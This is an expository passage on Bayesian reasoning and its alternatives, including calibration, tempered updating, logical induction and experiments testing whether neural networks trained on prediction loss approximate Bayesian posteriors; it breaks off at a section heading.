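A forecaster can be approximately calibrated without any hypotheses about the weather, meaning that each probability she announces is close to the frequency of rain on the days she announces it. Suppose an opponent controls the weather and knows her method. If the method is deterministic, he can make it rain whenever she forecasts less than 0.5 and keep it dry otherwise, so that every number she announces is at least 0.5 away from the corresponding frequency. Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that she can avoid this by choosing her forecasts at random. If the opponent knows the probability that she will announce each number, but not which number she will pick that day, she can get as close to calibration as she likes in the long run, whatever the weather.

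*Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) gives a short proof that treats forecasting as a game against an opponent who decides whether it rains. The forecaster may announce only multiples of 1/k, such as tenths. Her loss is her calibration score, the average squared gap between each forecast and the frequency of rain on the days when she made it. If the opponent has to reveal his plan first, including how he will randomise, she can work out the chance of rain each day and round it to the nearest multiple of 1/k. This keeps her expected loss below 1/k over a long enough run. The minimax theorem implies that in a finite game like this, where both players may randomise, it makes no difference who has to reveal a plan first. So she also has a randomised method that keeps her expected loss below 1/k without knowing anything about his plan.

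Such a forecaster may still be nearly useless, like Dawid's, who announces the long-run frequency of rain every day. What she lacks is refinement, which measures how well a forecaster sorts unlike days into different groups. The Brier score is the sum of the calibration score and a refinement score, which is the average variance of the weather within each group of days that got the same forecast. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, illustrate this with a place where it rains every other day:

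| Forecasts on wet and dry days | Calibration score | Refinement score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 75% and 25% | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| 100% and 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The forecaster in the middle row isn't calibrated, yet she is far more useful than the one above her.

Stricter calibration tests help only up to a point. Some randomised forecaster would still pass if an examiner checked the forecasts separately on even days, on days after two dry ones, and under every other such rule that a computer program can express. Foster and Vohra explain what is missing by comparing calibration with the merging of Blackwell and Dubins. A calibrated forecaster will eventually find that her past forecasts fit what happened, whereas one whose opinions have merged with the truth can expect her forecasts to fit the future. They also describe Alvaro Sandroni's theorem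 that if a test must end after a finite time, and almost always passes a forecaster who knows the true probabilities, then an ignorant forecaster can pass it too. But passing without that knowledge may take a great deal of computation. Lance Fortnow and Vohra devised a quick test that an ignorant forecaster can pass only by factoring large numbers, which is probably infeasible.

The more worrying result for Bayesians is that a record of past frequencies can improve their forecasts. Foster and Hart prove that a forecaster's Brier score falls, in the long run, by its entire calibration component if each forecast is replaced with the frequency of rain on earlier days that got the same forecast. This works on any sequence and uses no hypotheses about the weather. Anna ends up forecasting about 0.5 for the 65% coin. The correction would move her forecasts to about 0.65, which she couldn't reach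 by conditionalizing on her two hypotheses, and cut her average penalty from 0.25 to 0.2275.

### Learning more slowly than Bayes' rule prescribes

In prediction with expert advice, a problem studied in computer science, a forecaster combines several experts' forecasts without assuming that any of the experts is right. The usual method is exponential weighting. After each outcome, she multiplies each expert's weight by e^(−η × loss), where η (eta) is a learning rate she chooses, and then rescales the weights to sum to 1. Under log loss, an expert who gave probability p to what happened has a loss of −ln p, so the factor is p^η. When η = 1, this factor is the likelihood, and her weights are Bayesian posteriors.

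At learning rates other than 1, the weights differ from Bayesian posteriors, and the method is called tempered updating. Suppose the two experts are "fair" and "80% heads", with equal starting weights. At rate 1/2, three heads multiply the weight of the biased coin by √0.512 = 0.716 and that of the fair coin by √0.125 = 0.354. The credence in the biased coin is then 0.716 / (0.716 + 0.354), or about 0.67, whereas Bayes' rule gives 0.80.

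Rate 1 has a strong guarantee under log loss, even if no expert is right. The probability that Anna gives to a whole sequence of flips is the average of the two experts' probabilities, so it is at least half of the better one's. Her total log loss therefore never exceeds the better expert's by more than ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however long the sequence. But the guarantee compares her only with the experts she has, and both may be poor. The table shows how four learning rates do when the drawer is as described, and when the coin actually lands heads 65% of the time:

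| Learning rate | Credence in "biased" after three heads | Expected Brier penalty for that credence, if the drawer is as described | Forecast of heads after 65 heads and 35 tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.65 |
| 1/2 | 0.67 | 0.176 | 0.60 |
| 1 (Bayes' rule) | 0.80 | 0.158 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.177 | 0.51 |

If Anna's description of the drawer is right, Bayes' rule has the lowest expected penalty. With the 65% coin, the less she learns, the better she forecasts. That is partly luck, since the average of 0.5 and 0.8 happens to be 0.65. But a mixture of false hypotheses can predict better than any one of them, and Bayes' rule can remove that advantage by moving nearly all the weight to one hypothesis.

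Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, found a less contrived failure. They generated points around a flat line at zero. A fair coin toss decided whether each point had a random horizontal position and some vertical noise, or lay at exactly (0, 0). Their Bayesian learner considered polynomial curves up to degree 50 and assumed that the noise was the same everywhere. Every hypothesis was therefore wrong about the noise, though the simplest had exactly the right curve. Given 100 points, standard Bayesian updating produced a curve with spurious wiggles and predicted badly by squared error, while updating with a learning rate of about 0.4 predicted well. In their larger experiments, the posterior moved to increasingly complex models as the data grew. The easy points at (0, 0) caused the failure, and standard Bayes did very well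 without them.

This happens because an average over many complicated models can behave quite differently from any one of them, and can achieve a better log loss than the best single hypothesis. Bayes' rule favours whatever lowers log loss, so here it favoured models with worse curves. Grünwald and van Ommen say that someone who cares only about log loss can use standard Bayes. A failure like this would therefore not show up in a language model's pretraining loss, and would matter only if people used the model's predictions for a task scored differently.

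Choosing the learning rate is the difficult part. In their experiments, putting a prior on the rate and updating it by Bayes' rule didn't slow learning nearly enough. Their method, SafeBayes, chooses the rate by checking how well each candidate would have predicted each data point from the earlier ones. It chooses a rate well below 1 only when the standard posterior fails to concentrate, so it barely slows learning when the model is correct. They caution that it is not yet known how often real data cause such failures.

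### Favouring good explanations

The philosopher Igor Douven defends a rule that lets a reasoner learn faster than Bayes' rule does in some directions. The reasoner multiplies each prior by its likelihood, adds a fixed bonus to the hypothesis that best explains all the evidence so far, and then rescales. With a bonus of 0.1 after each flip, three heads would raise Anna's credence in the biased coin to 0.88.

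Douven tested the rule on a simulated urn of ten balls, each violet or green, with an equal prior on each of the eleven possible mixtures. For each mixture, he ran a thousand simulations of 500 draws with replacement. He recorded when the credence in the true mixture first passed 0.9, and the draw at which this happened most often came earlier for his rule than for Bayes' rule. In runs of 1,000 draws, his rule was also more likely to have the better Brier score at each of five checkpoints. He suggests that a researcher who wants to announce a new treatment before her competitors would have reason to use it.

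Richard Pettigrew, co-author of the dominance argument for conditionalization, replied that Douven's first measure rewards haste. Suppose someone ignores everything until the tenth draw, then becomes certain that the urn contains as many violet balls as she has drawn, and never changes her mind. If she is ever right, she is right on the tenth draw, and by that measure she beats both serious rules.

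On the second measure, Douven noted that his rule usually wins by a little but sometimes loses by a lot. The same happens with Anna's coins. After three heads, the coin is biased in about 80% of cases, and in those cases the bonus lowers the Brier penalty by 0.023. In the other 20% it raises the penalty by 0.121, so the average penalty is lower under Bayes' rule (0.158 against 0.163). Pettigrew compares preferring the rule that wins more often to giving a patient a drug that is equally likely to help very slightly, to help slightly, or to make her far worse. He adds that a Bayesian who needs to act early can act at a lower credence.

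Douven has also pointed out that Bayes' rule would produce the same posteriors as his rule if it started from a different prior. That prior would contradict the known chances. To imitate the bonus for a single flip while still expecting heads with probability 0.65, Anna would have to treat the 80% coin as landing heads 85% of the time and the fair coin 44%.

Douven and Sylvia Wenmackers later simulated groups whose members also averaged their credences with those of like-minded neighbours, and the bonus helped again. But a Bayesian wouldn't learn from other people's opinions by averaging, so neither group followed Bayes' rule throughout. The case for the bonus is therefore fairly weak when the hypotheses and their likelihoods are known. The experiments on learning rates give better support to Douven's broader suggestion that a rule with an adjustable setting can suit circumstances that a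 fixed rule doesn't.

### When the calculation is too hard

All these comparisons assume that the reasoner can compute the Bayesian answer. A hundred yes-or-no variables have about 10³⁰ possible combinations, which is too many to list. Researchers often use a Bayesian network instead, which records how each variable depends directly on a few others, as a symptom might depend on two or three diseases. This makes the probabilities easy to write down, but the computer scientist Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that calculating with them can still be intractable.

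The proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle is to decide whether the letters in a formula can be made true or false so that every clause, such as "A or B or not C", holds. In the network, a fair coin decides whether each letter is true, and a final variable is true when every clause holds and false otherwise. The probability that the final variable is true is above zero exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A method that always calculated this probability quickly would therefore solve every puzzle of this type quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

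In 1993, Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved that it is just as hard to estimate a posterior with a guaranteed error within any fixed margin smaller than 0.5. To see why, suppose we could get such estimates, and we condition on the formula being satisfied. If the estimate for "A is true" is above 0.5, the real posterior must be above 0, so some solution makes A true. Otherwise the posterior must be below 1, so some solution makes A false. We fix A at that value and repeat the process for B and each remaining letter, which solves the puzzle.

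These are worst-case results. Many networks are easy to calculate with, including those whose links form a simple tree, and sampling often gives good estimates. But if the usual belief about these puzzles is right, no efficient system can even roughly approximate the correct posterior on every problem, however its developers train it. A claim that a system is approximately Bayesian therefore has to specify the class of problems it covers.

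### Uncertainty about logic

Bayesian theory also assumes that the reasoner knows every logical consequence of what she believes, which philosophers call logical omniscience. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) illustrates this with the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2. A coherent reasoner can't give a statement more credence than she gives its consequences, so she must be as sure about the digit as she is that 1 + 1 = 2. A real mathematician would give the claim about 10% credence and then start calculating. Her credence would change without any new observation to conditionalize on.

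Garrabrant and colleagues replace coherence with a condition that a computer can meet. They imagine a market in which a share in each mathematical sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true, and the share's price is the reasoner's credence. A theorem prover gradually reveals which sentences follow from the axioms. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader with a reasonably fast (polynomial-time) strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. This condition is weaker than the rule against Dutch books because it protects the reasoner only from traders with limited computing power.

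Suppose a program will print a single number, and the market prices "it prints 0" and "it prints 1" at $0.60 each. A trader who sells one share of each collects $1.20 and can owe at most $1. One such mistake does little harm, but if the market repeated it for program after program, a simple trader could keep profiting. The prices must therefore come to add up to no more than about $1, often long before anyone has run the programs. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains how the market values shares before the prover has settled them. The valuation uses every assignment of true and false consistent with the prover's output so far and with basic logic. Once the prover has shown that two sentences can't both be true, one share in each can pay at most $1 in total.

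The algorithm considers more possible traders as the days pass, limits how much each can lose, and searches for prices at which their combined trades would earn almost nothing in any outcome not yet ruled out. Much like the randomising forecaster, it guards against every opponent in a large class without modelling how the truth comes about. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that its credences become coherent in the limit, that it learns to assign a probability of about 10% to a distant digit of π being a 7 if no quick method predicts the digits, and that it comes to treat its future credences as more reliable than its present ones.

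"Logical Induction" acknowledges several drawbacks of its algorithm. The algorithm uses computing power inefficiently and doesn't select which questions to work on, and its guarantees hold only in the limit or with poor bounds on how long they take to apply. Nobody could use it to do mathematics. But it does prove that a reasoner can track truth, in a precise sense, while violating coherence at every finite time.

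### Which departures are mistakes?

Logical induction suggests that a limited reasoner's inconsistency is a mistake if a quick calculation would reveal it and the reasoner keeps making it. Holding credences of 0.8 in rain and 0.5 in no rain fails this standard, because simple addition shows that they total more than 1. A mathematician who gives 10% credence to a particular value for a digit of π she hasn't calculated passes. So does a language model that changes its credence about the digit after working through the calculation in writing.

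The best way to update depends on whether the hypotheses include the truth and whether the calculation is feasible. When a problem states every hypothesis and its likelihoods, and the arithmetic is short, neither a lower learning rate nor a bonus for explanations improves expected accuracy. When the reasoner has evidence that all her hypotheses are wrong, she may well do better by updating more slowly or correcting from past frequencies. She needs that evidence because updating slowly on every problem would also make her less accurate on the ones she has described correctly.

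It can be hard to tell from a system's outputs whether it has departed from Bayes' rule. Suppose a language model gives a credence of 0.67 in the 80% coin after three heads. If the prompt described the drawer exactly, the model has made a mistake. If the prompt was vaguer, the model might be updating at half speed or following Bayes' rule with more hypotheses. For example, a Bayesian who starts with credence 0.4 in the fair coin, 0.2 in a 65% coin and 0.4 in the 80% coin will have a credence of 0.66 in the 80% coin after three heads.

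## Does minimising prediction error make a network compute Bayesian posteriors?

Pretraining rewards a language model for predicting the next symbol well. If the training sequences come from many different sources, and nothing in a sequence names its source, the best possible prediction is Bayesian. This theorem about the loss has a short proof, but it is harder to find out whether real networks get close enough to the best possible loss for the theorem to describe them. Researchers have studied this by training small networks from scratch on artificial data, for which they can calculate the exact posterior.

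### What log loss rewards

*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) presents the argument as a theory of meta-learning, in which a network trains on many tasks so that it learns how to learn a new one. During training, a program repeatedly draws a task at random, generates a sequence from it, and adjusts the network's weights to lower the log loss on that sequence. For Anna's drawer, the program picks one of the two coins with equal probability, flips it several times, and shows the network only the results, not which coin it picked or that there are two.

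Let q(x) be the probability that the network gives to a whole sequence x, which is the product of the probabilities it gives to each flip in turn. The log losses on the individual flips then add up to −ln q(x). Let P(x) be the probability that the program generates x, averaged over tasks. With the two coins, P(x) is half the probability of x under the fair coin plus half its probability under the biased one. The network's expected loss splits into two parts:

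−Σ P(x) ln q(x) = −Σ P(x) ln P(x) + Σ P(x) ln [P(x)/q(x)]

The first term on the right is the entropy of the data, the loss that even a perfect predictor has because the flips are random. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of q from P, the extra loss from predicting with q when the data come from P. It can't be negative. Since ln z is never more than z − 1, the sum of P(x) ln [q(x)/P(x)], which is minus the divergence, is at most the sum of q(x) − P(x), which is zero. The divergence is zero only when q and P are the same. The network's predictions don't affect the entropy, so its expected loss is lowest when they match those of the mixture P exactly.

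A mixture may sound like a fixed compromise between the coins, but its forecast changes with every flip. The mixture gives three heads a probability of 0.3185 and four heads a probability of 0.5 × 0.4096 + 0.5 × 0.0625 = 0.2361. Its forecast of a fourth head after three is the ratio of these numbers, 0.74, which is what Anna got by calculating her posterior and averaging the two coins' predictions. The agreement is general. For any past observations and any next one,

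P(next | past) = Σ P(task | past) × P(next | task, past)

and the right-hand side is the posterior predictive.

Counting gives the same answer without algebra. Of a million training sequences, about 318,500 will begin with three heads, and about 236,100 of those will continue with a fourth. A network that has learned this frequency gives heads a probability of 0.74. Ortega and colleagues describe the training data as already filtered by Bayes' rule. In this example, 80% of the sequences that begin with three heads came from the biased coin. The table shows the loss for three possible forecasts at this point in a sequence.

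| Forecast of heads after three heads | Expected log loss (nats) | Excess over the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 (ignores the three flips) | 0.591 | 0.019 |
| 0.74 (posterior predictive) | 0.572 | 0 |
| 0.80 (treats the coin as certainly biased) | 0.582 | 0.010 |

The excesses are small, and they add to the total loss only in the 32% of sequences that begin this way. Rarer histories affect the total even less. Ten tails in a row turn up about once in 2,000 sequences, so a network could predict badly after them for a long time before training corrected it.

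### Paying for the calculation in advance

Statisticians normally do a new Bayesian calculation for each data set. A network trained this way does the heavy computation during training, then produces a forecast from the flips in one pass. Researchers call this amortised inference, because the computation done in training is spread over all later uses. Any updating on Anna's three heads therefore happens in the network's activations.

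Samuel Müller and colleagues turned the idea into a practical method in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (2022). They generated many data sets from a chosen prior and trained a transformer (the architecture behind most language models) to predict a hidden label in each one from the rest of its data. The trained network closely reproduced the predictions of Gaussian processes, a standard Bayesian method whose answers can be computed exactly. Transformers trained this way could also make predictions under priors for which exact calculation is infeasible.

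As Müller's method shows, whoever chooses the training data also chooses the prior. If the program had picked the biased coin in 90% of sequences, the best forecast after three heads would have been 0.79. The prior need not be sensible. A network trained on the two coins and then shown flips of the 65% coin should end up forecasting 0.5, as Anna did.

The theorem also describes only outputs. The printed table of coin flips would achieve the lowest possible loss on sequences of up to ten flips. A network might reach the same loss by counting heads and tails, keeping a running posterior, or memorising something like the table.

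### What the theorem requires

Four conditions must hold for the theorem to apply to a real network. Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023) state two of them in *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions*. The first is realizability, which means that some setting of the weights produces the ideal predictions. The second is convergence, which means that training finds that setting.

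A lack of memory is the clearest example of how realizability can fail. A network that can't use earlier flips has to make the same forecast whatever they were, and for the two coins its best forecast is 0.65. Genewein and colleagues prove that a predictor without memory, however large, can't in general match the Bayesian mixture.

Convergence is harder to guarantee. Ortega and colleagues call it "a very strong assumption" that training reaches the minimum, and they say the difficulty depends on the task. When predicting coin flips, the order of past flips doesn't matter, so a network can treat all histories with the same counts of heads and tails alike. There are about two million histories of zero to twenty flips, but only 231 pairs of counts. In a task without such regularities, a network might have to learn a separate response to each history, and the number of histories grows exponentially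 with their length.

The network also needs enough data. Training minimises the average loss on the training sequences, and the network gets the lowest loss by matching the frequencies in those sequences. If there were only twenty records of Anna's experiment, about six would begin with three heads. If the fourth flip happened to be heads in all six, a sufficiently flexible network would get its lowest training loss by predicting heads with certainty after three heads.

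Finally, the guarantee covers only sequences drawn from the training mixture. If a network is trained on sequences of ten coin flips, training never penalises its predictions for an eleventh. It may still predict the eleventh flip well, but that would depend on how it generalises, which the theorem does not cover.

### Tests against the exact answer

*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) tested the theory on fourteen simple tasks. In ten, the networks predicted draws from a distribution with an unknown parameter, such as a coin's bias or the mean of a bell curve. In the other four, they chose repeatedly between two slot machines and were trained on reward instead of log loss. Each episode had twenty steps. The networks were LSTMs, an older design that reads one item at a time and carries forward a memory of fixed size.

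On each task, the behaviour of ten trained LSTMs was almost indistinguishable from that of the exact Bayesian solution. LSTMs that started with different random weights behaved differently early in training but ended up behaving the same way. Networks that saw only the last few observations performed much worse, as one would expect when a network can't implement the ideal predictor.

Predicting a coin with a fixed bias requires only the counts of heads and tails so far. Genewein and colleagues made the bias change at unknown points in a sequence of 256 flips. A good predictor then has to work out how many of the earlier flips are still relevant, and there are 2²⁵⁵ ways to divide the sequence into segments. Exact Bayesian prediction is feasible only for certain priors over the changes, and it requires clever algorithms. One such prior has a change at the midpoint with probability 1/2, then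 another at the midpoint of each half with probability 1/2, and so on.

They trained five kinds of network, including LSTMs and transformers, from ten random starting points each. On data from this prior, the best run of each kind was close to optimal, except for the simplest recurrent network, which was slightly worse. On data from a second prior, which allows changes anywhere, every network in every run matched the exact algorithm almost perfectly.

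Their most informative test used data that violated the training prior. Networks trained on the second prior did about as well on this data as the exact algorithm for that prior, which also made the wrong assumptions. Among networks trained on the first prior, those that had fitted it better tended to do worse on the new data. This supports the claim that a network acquires the prior of its training data, including that prior's mistakes. All the networks, which had trained on sequences of 256 flips, also fell further behind the exact algorithm as the researchers lengthened the test sequences to 4,096 flips, though the LSTMs fell behind least.

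Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, tried a much broader prior, taken from Solomonoff induction. This is an idealised Bayesian method whose hypotheses are all possible computer programs, with shorter programs given higher prior probability. It can't be computed, but Grau-Moya and colleagues could still generate training data by running random programs, stopping each after at most 1,000 steps or 256 symbols of output.

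Before that, they tested their networks on an easier family of sources, in which the chance of each symbol depends on a varying number of earlier symbols. An exact Bayesian algorithm exists for these sources. The largest transformers matched it, and the largest LSTMs came close. On sequences four times as long as those in training, the transformers failed and the LSTMs did best.

No exact answer was available for the random programs, so the researchers could only compare the networks' loss with an upper limit calculated from the length of the program behind each sequence. All the networks had a loss below this limit, but the limit is loose. Transformers trained on the programs also did somewhat better than chance on a separate set of algorithmic problems. These results show that the networks learned many patterns, but not how close their predictions were to Solomonoff's. Grau-Moya and colleagues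 say they can't guarantee that their networks share the universality of Solomonoff's predictor.

### How close, and for which networks?

*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) reports the most precise match to the exact posterior. In one of its tasks, each sequence uses a new secret code that pairs twenty symbols one-to-one with twenty partners. The network sees some of the pairs and must predict the partner of a new symbol. The exact posterior spreads probability evenly over the partners not yet taken, so after seventeen pairs, each of the remaining three gets 1/3. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible codes, too many for the network to have memorised.

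Their second task uses a hidden Markov model, a system that moves at random among hidden states and emits a visible symbol at each step. Every sequence begins with a description of a new five-state system. An ideal observer predicts the next symbol by keeping a posterior over the hidden states. At each step she works out where the system might have moved, then conditionalizes on the symbol she sees.

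Agarwal and colleagues mainly measured the gap between the entropy of the network's forecast and that of the exact forecast. For a transformer with about 2.7 million weights, the gap averaged 0.003 bits on the codes and 0.000075 bits on the hidden states. They then added a third task, in which the network had to look up the partner of a cue it had seen earlier, and compared several kinds of network. One was Mamba, a recent design that, like an LSTM, compresses the past into a fixed-size state, with the input determining what is kept. Another was an MLP, a plain feedforward network that received the whole sequence at once.

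| Network | Codes: entropy error (bits) | Hidden states: entropy error (bits) | Recall: share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |
| MLP | 1.85 | 0.40 | at chance |

The transformer's error on the hidden states is about 650 times larger here than in the headline result. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to using a smaller network for the comparison instead of one optimised for the task, but they report about 2.7 million weights for both. Whatever the cause, the extreme precision evidently depends on details of the set-up, and a typical transformer might not achieve it.

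Entropy is also an incomplete measure, because forecasts of 0.74 and 0.26 for heads have the same entropy but favour opposite outcomes. The researchers therefore checked the full distributions too. On the hidden-state task, they report an average KL divergence of 0.00011 nats and an average total variation distance (the largest gap between the two probabilities of any event) of 0.018. If both averages cover the same forecasts, they can't both be right, because by Pinsker's inequality that KL divergence would limit the average distance to about 0.007, but either number would still mean a close match.

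Agarwal and colleagues conclude from the table that LSTMs can gather evidence about something fixed but can't follow a hidden state that changes. That seems too strong, because the LSTMs in Genewein's experiment followed a coin whose bias kept changing and came close to the exact algorithm. One difference is that the rules for those changes were the same throughout training, whereas Agarwal's networks had to read new rules at the start of every sequence. Agarwal's LSTM may have failed to use the rules it was given, or the training procedure may not have suited it.

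The cause of the MLP's failure is also unclear. A large enough feedforward network can represent any reasonable function of a fixed-length sequence, so this one may have been too small, or training may not have found a good setting of its weights. The theorem applies equally to all four networks because they had the same loss and the same ideal answer, so how close each came to that answer depended on its architecture and training.

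### What the networks do inside

A network with nearly perfect outputs might still be doing something unlike Bayesian updating. Ortega and colleagues trained a small LSTM on sequences of ten flips from coins whose biases were drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, then plotted its memory after each flip. An ideal predictor for these coins needs only the numbers of heads and tails, so "heads, tails" and "tails, heads" should land on the same point in the plot. The plot formed a grid much like the one the theory predicts, with one place for each pair of counts. There would be no reason to expect this grid if the network had stored each sequence separately, as in a lookup table.

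To measure the similarity, Mikulik and colleagues trained a small network to translate the LSTM's memory into the ideal predictor's counts, and another to translate in the opposite direction. If a translation is good, feeding the translated memory into the other system should give the same forecasts. The forecasts matched well when translating from the LSTM to the ideal predictor, but less reliably the other way, probably because the LSTM's memory holds more information than it needs. For example, it may store "heads, tails, heads" and "tails, heads, heads" differently even though they call for the same forecast, since the loss doesn't penalise this.

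They also report that on the slot-machine tasks, they could decode the ideal agent's states quite well even from the memories of untrained LSTMs. A large random network tends to give each history a distinct memory state, from which a flexible enough decoder can recover almost anything about that history. So successful decoding by itself is poor evidence that training taught the network to keep a posterior.

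In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Adam Shai and colleagues used a much less flexible translator, a linear map. They trained transformers on the output of hidden Markov models and applied the map to the residual stream, the list of numbers that each layer of a transformer reads and adds to. For some hidden Markov models, an ideal observer's posteriors over the hidden states form a fractal when plotted. Shai and colleagues recovered that fractal from the residual stream. A linear map can stretch, rotate and flatten data, but it can't create such a shape from unrelated data.

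They also found that the stream held information about the posterior beyond the next symbol's probabilities, so, unlike in the two-coin case, a probe couldn't have worked it all out from the forecast. Two posteriors can imply the same forecast for the next symbol but different later forecasts, and the network still represented them differently. This distinction is useful even to a network trained only on the next symbol, because it will have to make the later forecasts too. The result is good evidence that the network represents posteriors, though decoding them doesn't establish that it uses them to make its predictions.

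Disabling parts of a network gives some evidence about whether the network uses them. A transformer uses attention to bring in information from earlier positions. Agarwal and colleagues trained a version of their transformer without attention in its top two layers and compared it with the full network on the hidden-state task.

| Length of sequence | Full transformer: entropy error (bits) | No attention in top two layers: entropy error (bits) |
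|---|---|---|
| 20 (as in training) | 0.000075 | 0.0016 |
| 30 | 0.0125 | 0.56 |
| 50 | 0.029 | 1.79 |

At the training length of 20, both networks look almost perfectly Bayesian. At length 50, the full transformer is still fairly accurate, but the other network's error is more than three quarters of the maximum entropy of a forecast over five symbols. The two must have learned different procedures, but their training losses barely differed, and testing only at length 20 would have given little reason to suspect a difference.

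### When the training tasks run into the thousands

In all the experiments described so far, the researchers could draw new tasks endlessly, or had so many that repeats hardly mattered, so the prior in the training data was the same as the prior they intended. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, made the two priors differ by training transformers on a fixed list of tasks. Their results are the main counterexample to the idea that networks converge on the posterior for their training data.

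Each task was a hidden rule that turned an input of eight numbers into one output by taking a weighted sum of the numbers and adding random noise. The transformer saw up to sixteen inputs from one task in turn, and predicted each output from the examples before it. The researchers drew the weights for M tasks from a Gaussian distribution, with M ranging from a handful to about a million, and trained the network on only those tasks, with new inputs and noise each time.

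The training loss here was squared error rather than log loss. The same argument applies, except that the ideal network outputs only the mean of the posterior predictive distribution, because expected squared error is the unavoidable noise plus the squared distance between the prediction and that mean.

Two Bayesian estimators serve as reference points. The first, which we call the list estimator, assigns equal prior probability to each of the M training tasks and none to any other task. It has the lowest possible training loss. The second, ridge regression, is exactly Bayesian for a Gaussian prior over all possible weights. It is the best estimator for new tasks drawn in the same way as the training tasks.

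A version with one input shows how much the list estimator and ridge regression can differ. Suppose the list contains two tasks, with weights 1 and −1, and the first example has input 1 and output 0.4. At the noise level Raventós and colleagues used, the list estimator gives the first task a posterior of 0.96, so its estimate of the weight is 0.92. Ridge regression estimates 0.32. If the true weight is 0.4, more examples will bring the ridge estimate to 0.4, but the list estimator's posterior for the first task will approach 1 because, like Anna with the 65% coin, it can only assign probability to the hypotheses it has.

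With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformers behaved like the list estimator. They did as well as possible on the tasks they had trained on and badly on new ones. As the number of training tasks grew, they approached ridge regression much faster than the list estimator did. They became far better than the list estimator at new tasks and slightly worse at the training tasks.

Raventós and colleagues showed the networks more sequences from each task to test whether they had failed to learn the list because training was too short. Below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, the extra training moved the networks towards the list estimator, as the theorem suggests. Above the threshold, it moved them towards ridge regression, although the list estimator still had a lower training loss. At 32,768 tasks, even the shorter runs included about 3,900 sequences from each task.

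Several further results bear on the explanation:

- Perhaps the network remembers the list but blurs it. The researchers built a blurred list estimator, replacing each task with a small Gaussian cloud whose width they chose to give the best results on new tasks. The transformers still did better.
- The threshold roughly doubled each time the researchers doubled the number of inputs, from about 16,000 tasks with eight inputs to about 65,000 with thirty-two. The space of possible tasks grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so a learner that had to cover that space with examples would need vastly more.
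- Weight decay, a training method that keeps the weights small, lowered the threshold. Making a small network wider or deeper raised it.
- Small networks with few tasks first moved towards ridge regression and later turned away from it. The more tasks there were, the later they turned. Beyond about a thousand tasks they never turned back during the run, even though the trend from smaller numbers predicted that they would.

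When Raventós and colleagues trained small networks four times as long, the threshold stayed between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. They conclude that the way the network learns changes at the threshold, and that undertraining can't be the whole explanation. They acknowledge, though, that every run was finite and used a learning rate that declined over time.

### A failure of the theorem, or a broader prior?

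The theorem identifies the predictor with the lowest loss. The experiment doesn't refute it, because above the threshold the networks didn't reach that loss. Training probably failed to converge, since extra training took the networks further from the list estimator, though the larger lists may also have been more than the networks could represent. The experiment does refute the assumption that a network with plenty of data will end up at the minimum.

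"Non-Bayesian" in the paper's title therefore has a narrow meaning. The networks departed from the posterior for the tasks on their list but came to agree with the posterior for the distribution from which the list was drawn. One could say they were Bayesian all along, with a broader prior than the training data strictly supported.

That reply is informative because the researchers chose the Gaussian prior before training, when they used it to draw the tasks. Finding a prior after the fact would explain nothing, since Wald's theorem implies that nearly every sensible procedure is Bayesian for some prior. When the researchers drew the tasks from a differently shaped distribution instead, the networks above the threshold matched the best estimator for that distribution. So the networks had learned the pattern behind a finite list of examples, rather than just falling back on a built-in preference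 for ridge regression.

The networks between the two extremes are harder to explain. With a thousand tasks, they matched neither estimator, and the blurred list didn't describe them either. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft et al., 2025) proposes that a network's predictions are a weighted average of two strategies, one that memorises the training tasks and one that uses the broader distribution. In this model, training updates the weights on the strategies much as a Bayesian would update credences in two hypotheses. A strategy gains weight by predicting the data better and loses weight for being complex. The paper reports that the model predicts transformers' outputs almost perfectly throughout training, without using the networks' own weights.

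The trade-off fits what Raventós and colleagues saw. With eight weights per task, memorising 64 tasks takes 512 numbers and memorising 32,768 takes 262,144, while ridge regression needs no list of tasks. The benefit of memorising also shrinks as the list grows, because a longer list leaves fewer gaps, so its predictions are closer to those of ridge regression. Weight decay plausibly makes memorising harder and a larger network makes it easier, which would move the threshold in the directions the researchers found.

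The two accounts differ about what would happen with much more training. If the list correctly describes the training data, each new sequence is, on average, further evidence for it. A Bayesian choosing between the two strategies would eventually see enough evidence to outweigh any fixed penalty for complexity, and would memorise the list. Wurgaft and colleagues predict that networks do make this switch, but that the time it takes grows more than proportionally with the number of tasks. If so, a network above the threshold might only be at an early stage, and training it four times as long might be far too little to reveal the switch. Raventós and colleagues saw networks above the threshold still moving towards ridge regression when their runs ended. Much longer runs just above the threshold could settle the disagreement.

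It may be fortunate for accuracy that the networks didn't fully match the list estimator, which has the lowest possible training loss but can't learn a task outside its list. The transformers above the threshold were slightly less accurate than it on old tasks but nearly optimal on new ones. An evaluator who used the list as the reference prior would conclude that these networks depart from Bayes' rule, while one who used the Gaussian would conclude that they follow it almost perfectly.

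## Does learning by gradient descent weigh evidence as Bayes' rule does?

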